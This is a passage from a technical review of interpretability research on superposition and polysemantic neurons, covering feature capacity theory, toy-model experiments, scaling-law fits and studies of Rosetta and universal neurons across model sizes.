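$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, meaning it has a dimension to itself. Two features of equal length in opposite directions have a capacity of $1/(1+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ each, and three at 120 degrees in a plane have $\tfrac{2}{3}$ each. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

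Training therefore has a fixed amount of capacity to divide among features. The division is optimal only if moving a little capacity from one feature to another wouldn't lower the error, so a little more capacity must lower the error equally for every feature that has partial capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal reduction in error is still at least that large at full capacity, and gets nothing if the reduction is no larger than that even at zero capacity. This argument holds for any error that falls as capacity rises, provided that the network can implement every possible division.

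Scherlis and colleagues solved for the division in a network whose neurons square their inputs. Here $v_i$ is the importance of a feature and $k$ its kurtosis, a measure that is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. For $k$ above 3,

$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\tau - 2}{k-3}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

where $\tau$ is the importance at which a feature earns a whole dimension. Its value follows from the budget, so it falls as the layer gets wider. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, returns to capacity don't diminish and features never need to share: each is either ignored or has its own dimension.

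Suppose there are four features with importances of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a kurtosis of 11, which corresponds to being present on roughly 16% of inputs. The formula gives these capacities:

| Importance | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

As the layer widens, the feature with importance 2 is first ignored, then shares a unit, and finally gets a unit of its own. This is the clearest theoretical support for the view that extra width lets units specialise, but it depends on there being only four features.

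Rarer features make sharing more common. A feature shares if its importance lies between $2\tau/(k-1)$ and $\tau$, where $k$ is the kurtosis. At a kurtosis of 11, this range spans a factor of 5 in importance. For features present on 1% of inputs, the kurtosis is about 180 and the range spans a factor of about 90, which lets many more features share before the least important ones drop out.

Extra width also helps features that still have to share. For $r$ represented features with directions of equal length, the smallest possible average squared overlap, which Guo and colleagues use to estimate interference, is

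$$\frac{r - m}{m(r-1)}$$

With 10,000 features, it falls from 0.0099 in 100 dimensions to 0.0009 in 1,000, and to zero in 10,000.

### Sharing by accident

A network can represent two features with the same neuron even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it arises. Before training, each feature is by chance slightly better matched to one neuron than to the others. The training objective pushes a feature's weights up in proportion to their size, while a penalty on activity pushes them all down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until the feature depends on a single neuron. If two features started out best matched to the same neuron, both may end up depending on it.

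With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any given pair starts on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2m}$$

If 1,000 features are each assigned to a random neuron in a layer of 10,000, about 50 pairs of features will share a neuron on average, even though the layer has ten neurons per feature. With 1,000,000 neurons, the average falls to 0.5 pairs. To make sharing unlikely, a layer needs roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

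Only about half of the collisions last. If the two features have weights of the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing one or both of them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output keeps the features distinct, as in the two-feature example, so training does not push them onto separate neurons. This predicts about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the predicted number falls from 64 to 4 as the number of neurons rises from 256 to 4,096, and experiments over this range matched the prediction well.

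Here too, the benefit of width depends on the list of features staying fixed. If a layer of 1,000,000 neurons represents 100,000 features instead of 1,000, the expected number of collisions is 5,000, or 0.05 per feature, the same rate as for 1,000 features in 10,000 neurons.

The setup favours accidental sharing in one respect. Each training input contained a single feature, so two features on one neuron never appeared together and sharing never caused an error. A reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on how often they do, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together. They also note that a penalty on activity is uncommon in practice, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise can have the same effect. Noise and activity penalties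 are also among the pressures that efficient coding relies on to align features with neurons, so the pressures that align one feature with a neuron can also align two features with the same neuron.

### What happened when researchers added neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) varied the number of neurons while holding the features fixed. They randomly compressed 512 features, about 8 of which were active at a time, into 64 numbers. A layer of neurons then had to recover the original values. To score a neuron, they activated each feature alone and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all 512. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

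Adding neurons lowered the error until there was about one per feature, after which the error barely changed. The share of neurons in the layer that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature and then fell, although their number kept rising. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised the share in the largest networks.

Some features ended up with two neurons. Together, the two could distinguish a feature that was really present from one that only seemed present because of interference, so neurons beyond one per feature had some use.

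Width alone didn't determine how monosemantic the networks became. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons that differed only in their learning rate, the size of the steps in training. All reached the same error, but the lowest rates produced many polysemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had a monosemantic neuron of their own and 5 had two. Starting training with strongly negative constants in the neurons, so that none was active at first, produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate. Extra neurons made these solutions possible without raising the error, but the solutions didn't lower it either. When the networks had to compute absolute values instead, the more monosemantic ones did have lower error.

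Even the cleanest networks had about as many polysemantic neurons as the layer had inputs: 33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. These neurons mainly adjusted the confidence of the network's output. Larger language models usually have wider inputs as well as more neurons, so if they have a similar group of polysemantic neurons, it would grow with the model.

The number of active features also mattered. Once about 128 features were active at a time, twice the number of inputs, almost no monosemantic neurons were left. The compressed input no longer held enough information to recover the features exactly, and adding neurons can't fix that.

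### Why less overlap may not produce selective neurons

Capacity depends only on the angles and lengths of feature directions, so a rotation like the one that mixed French and JavaScript doesn't change it. The theory therefore needs something other than capacity to explain why features would align with neurons.

The neurons' nonlinearity can align features with individual neurons when the task requires that nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When every feature was always present, each neuron represented one feature. When features were present 1% of the time, some neurons were selective and others mixed, and the selective ones tended to represent the most important features. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The experiment varied how rare the features were, not the network's width, but it shows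 that alignment can emerge without any penalty on activity.

The way features share dimensions also affects how hard the neurons are to interpret. In the basic toy model, features often overlap only in small groups, such as opposite pairs, so a rotation could make each neuron respond to only a few features. In the network of Scherlis and colleagues, all the sharing features form one large group, so neurons respond to many features under any rotation. Two layers with the same average capacity can therefore differ greatly in how selective their neurons are.

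All of this assumes that training moves neurons to where they are useful, which can fail in very wide networks. Suppose a network's output is

$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, a_i, \qquad c_i = \pm 1$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. If every activation shifts by $\delta$ in the helpful direction, the output changes by $\sqrt m\,\delta$. To change the output by 1, each of 10,000 neurons has to shift by only 0.01, and each of 1,000,000 by only 0.001. In the limit, the network learns while its neurons remain almost exactly the random mixtures they were before training, a regime known as lazy training. Extra width then adds more mixed neurons, however much room there is for features.

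Dividing by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ avoids this, because each activation then has to shift by 1 at every width. The outcome therefore depends on the parameterisation, which is how a developer scales initial weights, outputs and learning rates with width. Trained language models are not fully lazy, since random weights would be unlikely to produce a neuron for "return" in Go code. But if a developer's scaling rules make neurons change less during training in larger models, selectivity could fall with size for reasons unrelated to superposition.

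### When the list of features has no end

The researchers chose the number of features in every toy model here, but nobody knows how many features natural text has. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear with enough scale. They suggested that the answer depends on how quickly importance falls from one feature to the next.

Suppose the importances 8, 4, 2, 1 continue with 0.5, 0.25 and so on without end, again with a kurtosis of 11. By the capacity formula, at any width $m$ the first $m - 1$ features each have their own dimension and the next two share the last one. One dimension is therefore shared at every width, but it is a negligible fraction of a wide layer.

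Now suppose importance falls more slowly, so that the $i$-th most important feature has importance $1/i$. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, about 500 features have their own dimension and about 2,000 share the other 500. In a layer of 10,000 dimensions, about 5,000 features have their own and about 20,000 share the other 5,000. Every feature that shared dimensions in the narrower layer now has its own, but four out of five represented features still share, because the wider layer also represents less important features.

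## The case that wider layers fill with rarer features

If text has an effectively endless supply of useful features, each rarer than the last, a wider layer can always use its extra width to represent new ones, and neurons will keep responding to mixtures of features at every model size.

### How quickly features become rare

Words are the easiest features to count. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ close to 1. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) measured exponents of about 0.94 in two standard text collections. When $\alpha$ is exactly 1, the words ranked from 1,000 to 10,000 make up about as much of a text as those ranked from 10,000 to 100,000, because the sum of $1/i$ over any tenfold range is about the same. A network would then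 gain roughly as much each time it extended its list of features tenfold, although each new feature would add less. With an exponent of 2, each tenfold extension would add a tenth as much as the one before.

A vocabulary is finite, however, with about 50,000 entries in the larger of the two collections. More specific properties, such as the keyword "return" in Go code, can be combined and refined with no obvious limit. Anthropic suggested in its *Circuits Updates* (2024) that an enormous number of rare features might remain unextracted. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, gives some support for this, reporting that sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries consistently contained features for rarer concepts.

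The supply of rarer features may not be endless. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that feature strengths in dictionaries roughly follow a power law in the middle of the range but fall more steeply in the tail. The least-used features are therefore rarer than Zipf's law would suggest, though the steeper fall may also arise because dictionaries are bad at learning rare features.

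The other study, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), describes a case in which extra capacity goes mostly to common features. This happens if a common feature varies in so many ways that each additional direction still improves its reconstruction. Suppose frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the error on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ directions describe it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features discovered by a dictionary of size $N$ grows only as

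$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.6 times as many features. A wider model could conceivably likewise use its neurons for finer versions of what it already represents.

### Which features a wider network adds

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived a rule for which features a network learns first. Their simplest network learns a mixture of tasks, where task $k$ appears with frequency $\pi_k$ and its $j$-th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, meaning how much of that task's error the feature removes. The feature's utility is the product

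$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

and the best network with $N$ dimensions keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four dimensions uses all of them for the common task. More data doesn't change this, even though the same network could learn the rare task if trained on it alone. A network with five dimensions also learns the rare task's best feature, which has a higher utility than the common task's fifth feature (0.04).

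This rule says which features are worth learning, but not how training can learn something it seldom sees. In one of the experiments, the rarest task made up just 0.25% of the examples. Between those examples, training on common tasks keeps changing the same weights and can undo what the network has learned. Huang and colleagues proved a limit on the size of these changes. If $G$ is the gradient from the common tasks (the direction and size of the update they call for), then

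$$\|G\| \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\,\delta}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and $\delta$ is the error on those tasks that the network hasn't yet removed. A wider network can remove more of this error, after which the common tasks hardly change its weights. In the example above, going from 4 dimensions to 16 could lower $\delta$ from 0.21 to 0.06, which roughly halves the limit.

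To test this, they withheld a rare task for many training steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next.

The same pattern appeared in language models. Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models, an open family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks inserted. One task was to compare two tokens according to an arbitrary hidden ordering of 100 tokens, and the other was modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The tasks appeared at rates from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at rates where smaller ones failed, and they also solved examples they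 had not trained on. All but the smallest model had the same number of layers, so this is a better test of width than most comparisons between model sizes.

The researchers also examined how ordinary text updated the neurons most involved in the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, these updates had an average alignment of 0.10 with the direction that would improve the task, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, and the alignment varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the alignment was almost exactly zero, so ordinary text barely interfered with what these neurons had learned. The experiments stopped at 4 billion parameters, and the inserted tasks were far simpler than most of what a language model learns.

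These results are good evidence that larger models add rarer features, but not that the features share neurons. The feature directions in the theoretical network are at right angles by construction, so a network with $N$ dimensions represents exactly $N$ features and has no superposition. Its error depends only on the space that the directions span, so rotating them relative to the neurons doesn't change the error. The theory therefore explains which features a network learns, but not how it fits them into its dimensions or whether any neuron is selective.

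### More features than dimensions at every width

Guo and colleagues studied the packing directly in the toy model that compresses sparse features into a narrow layer and rebuilds them. They used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow layers, the features still split into two groups. Some had directions of substantial length, while the others had almost no length and were effectively dropped. As the layer widened, it represented more of the features, and eventually all 10,000.

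The layer always represented more features than it had dimensions. As it widened, the number of represented features per dimension rose until about the point where the layer represented every feature, then fell because there were no more to add.

The position of this peak follows from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of keeping it. Let $n$ be the number of features, $E$ the average number active at once, and $m$ the width. When $E$ is much smaller than $n$, the two costs per feature are approximately

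$$L_{\text{drop}} \propto \frac{E}{n}, \qquad L_{\text{keep}} \propto \frac{E^2}{n\,m}\log\frac{n}{E}$$

The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width. Keeping it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer widens. Keeping every feature becomes worthwhile when the two costs are similar, at a critical width of order

$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

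For $n = 10{,}000$ and $E = 50$, the critical width is $50 \times \ln 200$, or about 265, up to a constant factor. If a layer of that width represents all the features, it has about 38 per dimension, while a layer of width 1,000 has 10. Below the critical width, the loss falls only slowly as the layer widens, because most of it comes from dropped features. The loss falls as $1/m$ only well beyond that width.

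The formula also implies that doubling the critical width squares $n/E$ if $E$ stays fixed. A layer twice as wide could therefore represent about 2 million features instead of 10,000, or a hundred times as many per dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly finds that the number of features a layer can represent and make accessible grows exponentially with its dimensions when few are active at once. Computing new features takes more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a family of logical tasks for which the number of computed features can grow no faster than about $m^2/\log m$. Growth at that rate would still let features per neuron rise with width, so a lack of room for directions is unlikely to stop a wider layer from adding rare features.

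This depends on how many features are active at once. If 500 of the 10,000 features were active instead of 50, the critical width would rise to about 1,500. A larger model with ten times as many features active on each token could need much of its extra width just to limit interference.

When features differ in frequency, the layer represents the most frequent ones first and the rarest last, so the critical width rises. Frequent features also get more room and are subject to less interference, so in a heavily filled layer the rarest features should overlap most with others. However, Guo and colleagues examined only moderate differences in frequency. In their main example, frequency fell as $i^{-0.2}$, much more slowly than word frequency does.

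A wider layer can hold more features per dimension without making readings of them less accurate, because the average squared overlap between two features falls as the layer widens, even as it adds features. In a heavily filled layer of width $m$, that average is about $1/m$.

### Strong superposition and the $1/m$ law

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how overlap affects the loss. They used nearly the same toy model, but used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Positive weight decay shrinks the feature directions, and the rarest features disappear. In this weak superposition regime, the network represents roughly the $m$ most frequent features with little overlap. Negative weight decay produces strong superposition by pushing every direction towards a length of 1, so the network represents all the features and they overlap.

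In the weak regime, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores. If the $i$-th feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the total frequency of everything beyond the $m$-th feature gives

$$L \propto m^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

so the loss depends heavily on the data. In the strong regime, the loss comes from interference, which depends on squared overlaps of about $1/m$. The measured loss accordingly fell roughly as $1/m$ for very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. It fell faster only when frequencies were very uneven, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition also had lower losses.

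Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. It has one direction per token, so they treated tokens as the features. The head has to fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, and every token had a direction of substantial length, which is what strong superposition means here. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted the models' losses with

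$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is a separate constant for each family and dataset. The result was $\alpha_m = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. Doubling the width would then remove 47% of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50% if the exponent were exactly 1.

Developers usually train language models with positive weight decay, which suppresses superposition in the toy model, so something else must produce it in the output heads. Liu and colleagues suggest that the standard training loss may be responsible, because even an unimportant token causes less interference if it has a direction pointing away from those of other tokens.

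### Why a matching exponent does not establish the mechanism

The overlaps in the output head are weaker evidence than they look, because randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements don't cover the intermediate layers, so they support a claim only about the head. The number of tokens is also fixed, so a wider head gives the same tokens more room, which fits the case for less sharing better than the case for new features.

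Depth complicates the fit as well. In these families, the number of parameters grows roughly as $m^{2.5}$, so wider models also have more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes part of the loss to limited depth, and this part falls roughly as the inverse of the number of layers. A fit that uses only width therefore attributes the gains from both width and depth to width. A follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), fits separate terms for width and depth and finds good agreement with the Pythia and Chinchilla models. However, it sets both exponents to 1 in advance and describes the Pythia evidence on width and depth as less conclusive than the evidence on training time. Comparing models with the same number of parameters doesn't isolate width either, since the wider models then have fewer layers, as *The Model Shape Behind Scaling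 Laws* (2026) notes.

An exponent near 1 can also arise without superposition, since the weak regime gives exactly $1/m$ when $\alpha$ is 2. Token frequencies have an $\alpha$ near 1, which rules out this explanation if tokens are the relevant features, but nobody knows $\alpha$ for the features in the middle of a network. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the mainstream view still attributes power laws in the loss to power laws in the data.

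Nor does overlap always produce an exponent of 1. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports $1.30 \pm 0.01$ for a closely related model. Enoch and Dohmatob gave each word a fixed random direction in $N$ dimensions and trained a linear predictor of the next word. With a vocabulary of $d$ words and a Zipf exponent of 1, the error caused by limited width falls only as

$$\frac{\log(d/N)}{\log d}$$

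For 50,000 words, each doubling of the width reduces the error by 6% of the narrowest layer's error. This theory closely matched linear predictors trained on real text. The directions in that model overlap too, but they are fixed and the predictor has no nonlinearity to filter out interference. The scaling law therefore depends on how a network learns and reads out its features, as well as how much they overlap.

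A more convincing test would change the overlap in language models of the same width and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. Liu and colleagues did this in their toy model by varying weight decay, but for language models they only compared existing ones.

### What would happen to neurons

If a layer represents $r$ features with $m$ neurons, and each feature activates at least one neuron, then the average neuron responds to at least $r/m$ features. When the number of features grows as fast as the number of neurons, this ratio doesn't fall. In the example where importance falls as $1/i$, the layers with 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions both represent 2.5 features per dimension. The number of monosemantic neurons can still rise, but their share should stay level, or fall if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons.

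This assumes that features sharing a neuron are unrelated. A neuron for text in capital letters, for example, carries several narrower features without seeming mixed. If most of the new features were narrower versions of a broader one like this, neurons could carry more of them and still look selective. Superposition makes unrelated combinations more likely, since features that rarely occur together interfere least.

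Both this view and the view that extra room lets units specialise predict that most features on a fixed list will become cleaner as models in a family get larger. The two views disagree about features that only the larger model has. If extra width goes to rare features, the features found only in the larger model should be rarer and more mixed than those both models share.

A family of models that differ only in width would refute this view most directly if the wider models represented fewer features per neuron even though text still contained useful features they lacked. A rising share of monosemantic neurons would also count strongly against it, if researchers sampled the neurons at random instead of starting from features they already knew. The experiments by Huang and colleagues make it hard to argue that larger models only represent the same features more cleanly, but a wide model could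 still give each newly learned rare feature its own neuron.

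## The case that a selective minority separates from a mixed majority

The two preceding arguments could both be right, but about different neurons. In a wider layer, the most important features might get cleaner neurons while the remaining neurons represent mixtures of rarer features. Dravid and colleagues argue that this happens in both language and vision models, and that the number of clean neurons grows but their share of the total shrinks.

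### Finding neurons that recur

Nobody can inspect two million neurons by hand, so the argument relies on comparing neurons across networks. Two networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn the same important features, but unlikely to mix unrelated features in the same way. A neuron with a close counterpart in another network is therefore more likely to be selective. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) found such neurons in vision models with different designs and tasks, and called them Rosetta neurons. The 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues adds language models and examines how the number of Rosetta neurons changes with model size.

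The researchers compared two language models by running about 10 million tokens of text through both and correlating every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. Models often split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers divided it only at boundaries shared by both models and averaged the activations within each piece. For vision, they used 50,000 generated pictures to match image generators with models that recognise or represent images.

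Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's most correlated neuron anywhere in the other model. If neuron A1 correlates at 0.8 with B1, but B1 correlates at 0.9 with A2, then A1 and B1 don't match. Because the method sets no minimum correlation, a pair that correlates at only 0.3 does match if neither neuron has a better partner.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The vision models had up to 5 billion parameters and 600,000 neurons. Each comparison paired models of similar size from different families.

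### A growing count and a shrinking share

The number of Rosetta neurons, $R$, rose with the number of neurons, $N$, roughly as

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

At $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with fifty times as many neurons has about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons is about a fifth as large. The power laws fit with $R^2$ around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, so the evidence that the count grows more slowly than the network is stronger than the evidence for an exact power law.

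The matching procedure alone doesn't produce this trend. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't rise systematically with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, so that the two models' neurons were compared on different pieces of text, only 20 to 100 matches remained. Loosening the criterion so that two neurons matched if each was among the other's closest few raised the counts but left the exponents in a similar range.

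To separate the effect of model size from that of extra training text, the researchers compared pairs of Pythia models that had the same size and training data but different random starting weights. After 300 billion tokens, they found these matches:

| Parameters | Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
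| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent was 0.68 and had been stable since about 50 billion tokens. This is good evidence that model size matters separately from training time, though the control covers only models far smaller than the largest in the main comparison.

The pattern was different early in training. After 2 billion tokens, the two largest models had 9,770 matches, nearly twice as many as at the end, and the number of matches grew slightly faster with model size than the number of neurons did. A match evidently doesn't always mark a neuron that has finished specialising. Networks may at first share many simple responses that they later replace.

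In the earlier *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used a fixed standard instead. They compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted the highest correlation after randomly rotating that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over four other models, was above 0.5.

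By this standard, 4.2% of the neurons in GPT2-small were universal, but only 1.2% in GPT2-medium, which has almost three times as many neurons. The larger model even had fewer universal neurons in total, roughly 1,200 against 1,500. However, Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small, and only 1.3% of them were universal. The difference between families was thus as large as the apparent effect of size, and Gurnee and colleagues left the question open.

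The share also depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 raised the share in GPT-2 small models from 2.4% to 11.3%. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how many selective neurons a model has. Only comparisons made with the same method are informative, and a fixed threshold and mutual matching might show different trends.

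### A limited budget for clean neurons

Why would the count grow more slowly than the network? Dravid and colleagues explain it with a theory of how a network divides its neurons among features. They rank the features by importance, so that feature $r$ is the $r$-th most important, and define its isolation as

$$s_r = \frac{\text{variance from feature } r}{\text{variance from other features} + \text{noise}}$$

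in whichever neuron this ratio is highest. An isolation of 3 means that the feature accounts for 75% of that neuron's variance. Features with an isolation above 1 can't share their best neuron, because each would have to account for more than half its variance.

Isolation has diminishing returns. Someone who reads a feature from its best neuron still has a fraction $1/(1+s_r)$ of the original uncertainty about it. Raising the isolation from 0 to 1 removes half the uncertainty, while going from 100 to 101 removes almost nothing. The information gained is proportional to $\log(1+s_r)$, so the theory supposes that the network maximises

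$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $w_r$ is the feature's importance, which falls as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ above 1. The budget $\kappa N$ grows with the number of neurons because the theory limits the average variance per neuron and gives every neuron the same minimum of noise.

As with feature capacity, the marginal gain must be equal at the optimum. Here that gain is $w_r/(1+s_r)$ for every feature with any isolation, so $1+s_r$ falls with rank in the same way as importance does. If isolation reaches zero at rank $r_0$, then

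$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

and features beyond $r_0$ have no isolation.

Take $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, and treat the ranks as continuous. The budget then fixes $r_0$:

$$N = \int_1^{r_0}\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2 - 1\right]dr = (r_0 - 1)^2$$

Suppose a feature needs an isolation of at least 3 to produce a match. Then $(r_0/r)^2$ must be at least 4, so the features with rank $r \le r_0/2$ qualify.

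| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Last rank with any isolation ($r_0$) | 101 | 1,001 |
| Features past the threshold | about 50 | about 500 |
| Share of neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Mean isolation of these features | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| Isolation left over per remaining neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

With a hundred times as many neurons, the share of selective neurons falls tenfold while their average isolation rises tenfold. The other neurons become even less isolated. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the neuron polarization effect. The average neuron doesn't become more selective, because total isolation is proportional to $N$.

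In general, the theory predicts that the count grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Nobody has measured $\beta$ independently, so this agreement doesn't yet test the theory. In simulations, the researchers gave artificial neurons the predicted isolation scores and recovered exponents close to $1/\beta$. This shows that the matching procedure can count isolated features, but not that training divides neurons this way.

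### Cleaner on average, but not typically

Average isolation rises tenfold because of a few extreme cases at the top. The ten most important features take more than 90% of the budget at both sizes. In both models of the example, about half of the features past the threshold have an isolation above 15, and about a fifth have one above 99. The average selective neuron also gets between 91% and 92% of its variance from its main feature in both models.

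Individual features become much cleaner. The feature at rank 50 has an isolation of about 3 in the smaller model, barely above the threshold, and about 400 in the larger one. But features down to rank 500 also pass the threshold in the larger model, and the last of them have an isolation of only about 3. The theory therefore implies that features which already had clean neurons get cleaner ones, while the typical Rosetta neuron stays much the same. Tracking the same features across model sizes should show a clear improvement, but comparing the median Rosetta neuron at each size should show little.

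The falling share also depends on isolation growing without limit. Suppose isolation above 10 added no benefit, which seems reasonable because the feature already accounts for 91% of the neuron's variance at 10. The budget freed from the top features would then go to less important ones, and about 11% of neurons would pass the threshold at every size. Feature capacity has a limit of this kind, which is why the number of features with their own dimension could grow in proportion to width.

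A neuron with very high isolation must also have very high activation variance. In the example, an isolation of 2,000 requires a variance at least 2,000 times the average that the theory allows per neuron. Measuring how unevenly variance is spread across a layer's neurons would test this part of the theory fairly directly.

The prediction that most neurons are mixed depends on a separate assumption, that the number of represented features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons. The count of selective neurons doesn't depend on this. In the example with 1,000,000 neurons, only about 1,000 features get any isolation, so about 500 pass the threshold whether the network represents 2,000 features or 2 million. The other neurons have to be mixed if there are 2 million features, but if there are only 2,000, many of them could be copies of one another or almost always inactive. The slow growth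 in Rosetta neurons is therefore not evidence that the remaining neurons are mixed, and that has to be tested separately.

### Measuring the separation

Dravid and colleagues tested for polarisation in language models by comparing each neuron's output weights with the direction of every token in the vocabulary and calculating the kurtosis of the similarities. Kurtosis is high if a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. As the Pythia models got larger, the average kurtosis rose for Rosetta neurons and stayed near the level of random directions for other neurons. The same pattern appeared in OPT and Qwen2.5.

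Independent evidence supports using this measure. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% of those in OLMo-7B.

But low kurtosis is weaker evidence that a neuron is mixed. During training, high kurtosis develops mainly in the middle and final layers, whose outputs are closer to the prediction. A selective neuron in an early layer may mostly affect later neurons instead of particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that control how active an attention head is. This function is coherent, but it need not favour any set of tokens.

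A second test used the kurtosis, across inputs, of each neuron's value before the function $\sigma$ is applied. In Pythia and in OpenCLIP, a family of vision models, kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed flat or fell for the others. Like sparseness, kurtosis doesn't show which inputs a neuron groups together. An on-off neuron that is active on 1% of tokens has a kurtosis of about 98, whatever those tokens are.

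Halving how often such a neuron is active roughly doubles its kurtosis. If larger models have Rosetta neurons for rarer features, the average kurtosis of those neurons will be higher even if they are no cleaner than the ones in smaller models. A few extreme neurons can also raise the average, as in the worked example, and checking the median would help rule this out.

The researchers ran a third test on the vision models, one closer to the ordinary meaning of selectivity. They showed the AI model GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron, with maps of where in each picture the neuron responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained the responses. As OpenCLIP models increased in size, GPT-5.4 judged a growing fraction of their Rosetta neurons to be monosemantic, meaning that one feature explained the responses, but a shrinking fraction of their other neurons. The DINOv2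 vision models and the image generators showed the same trends.

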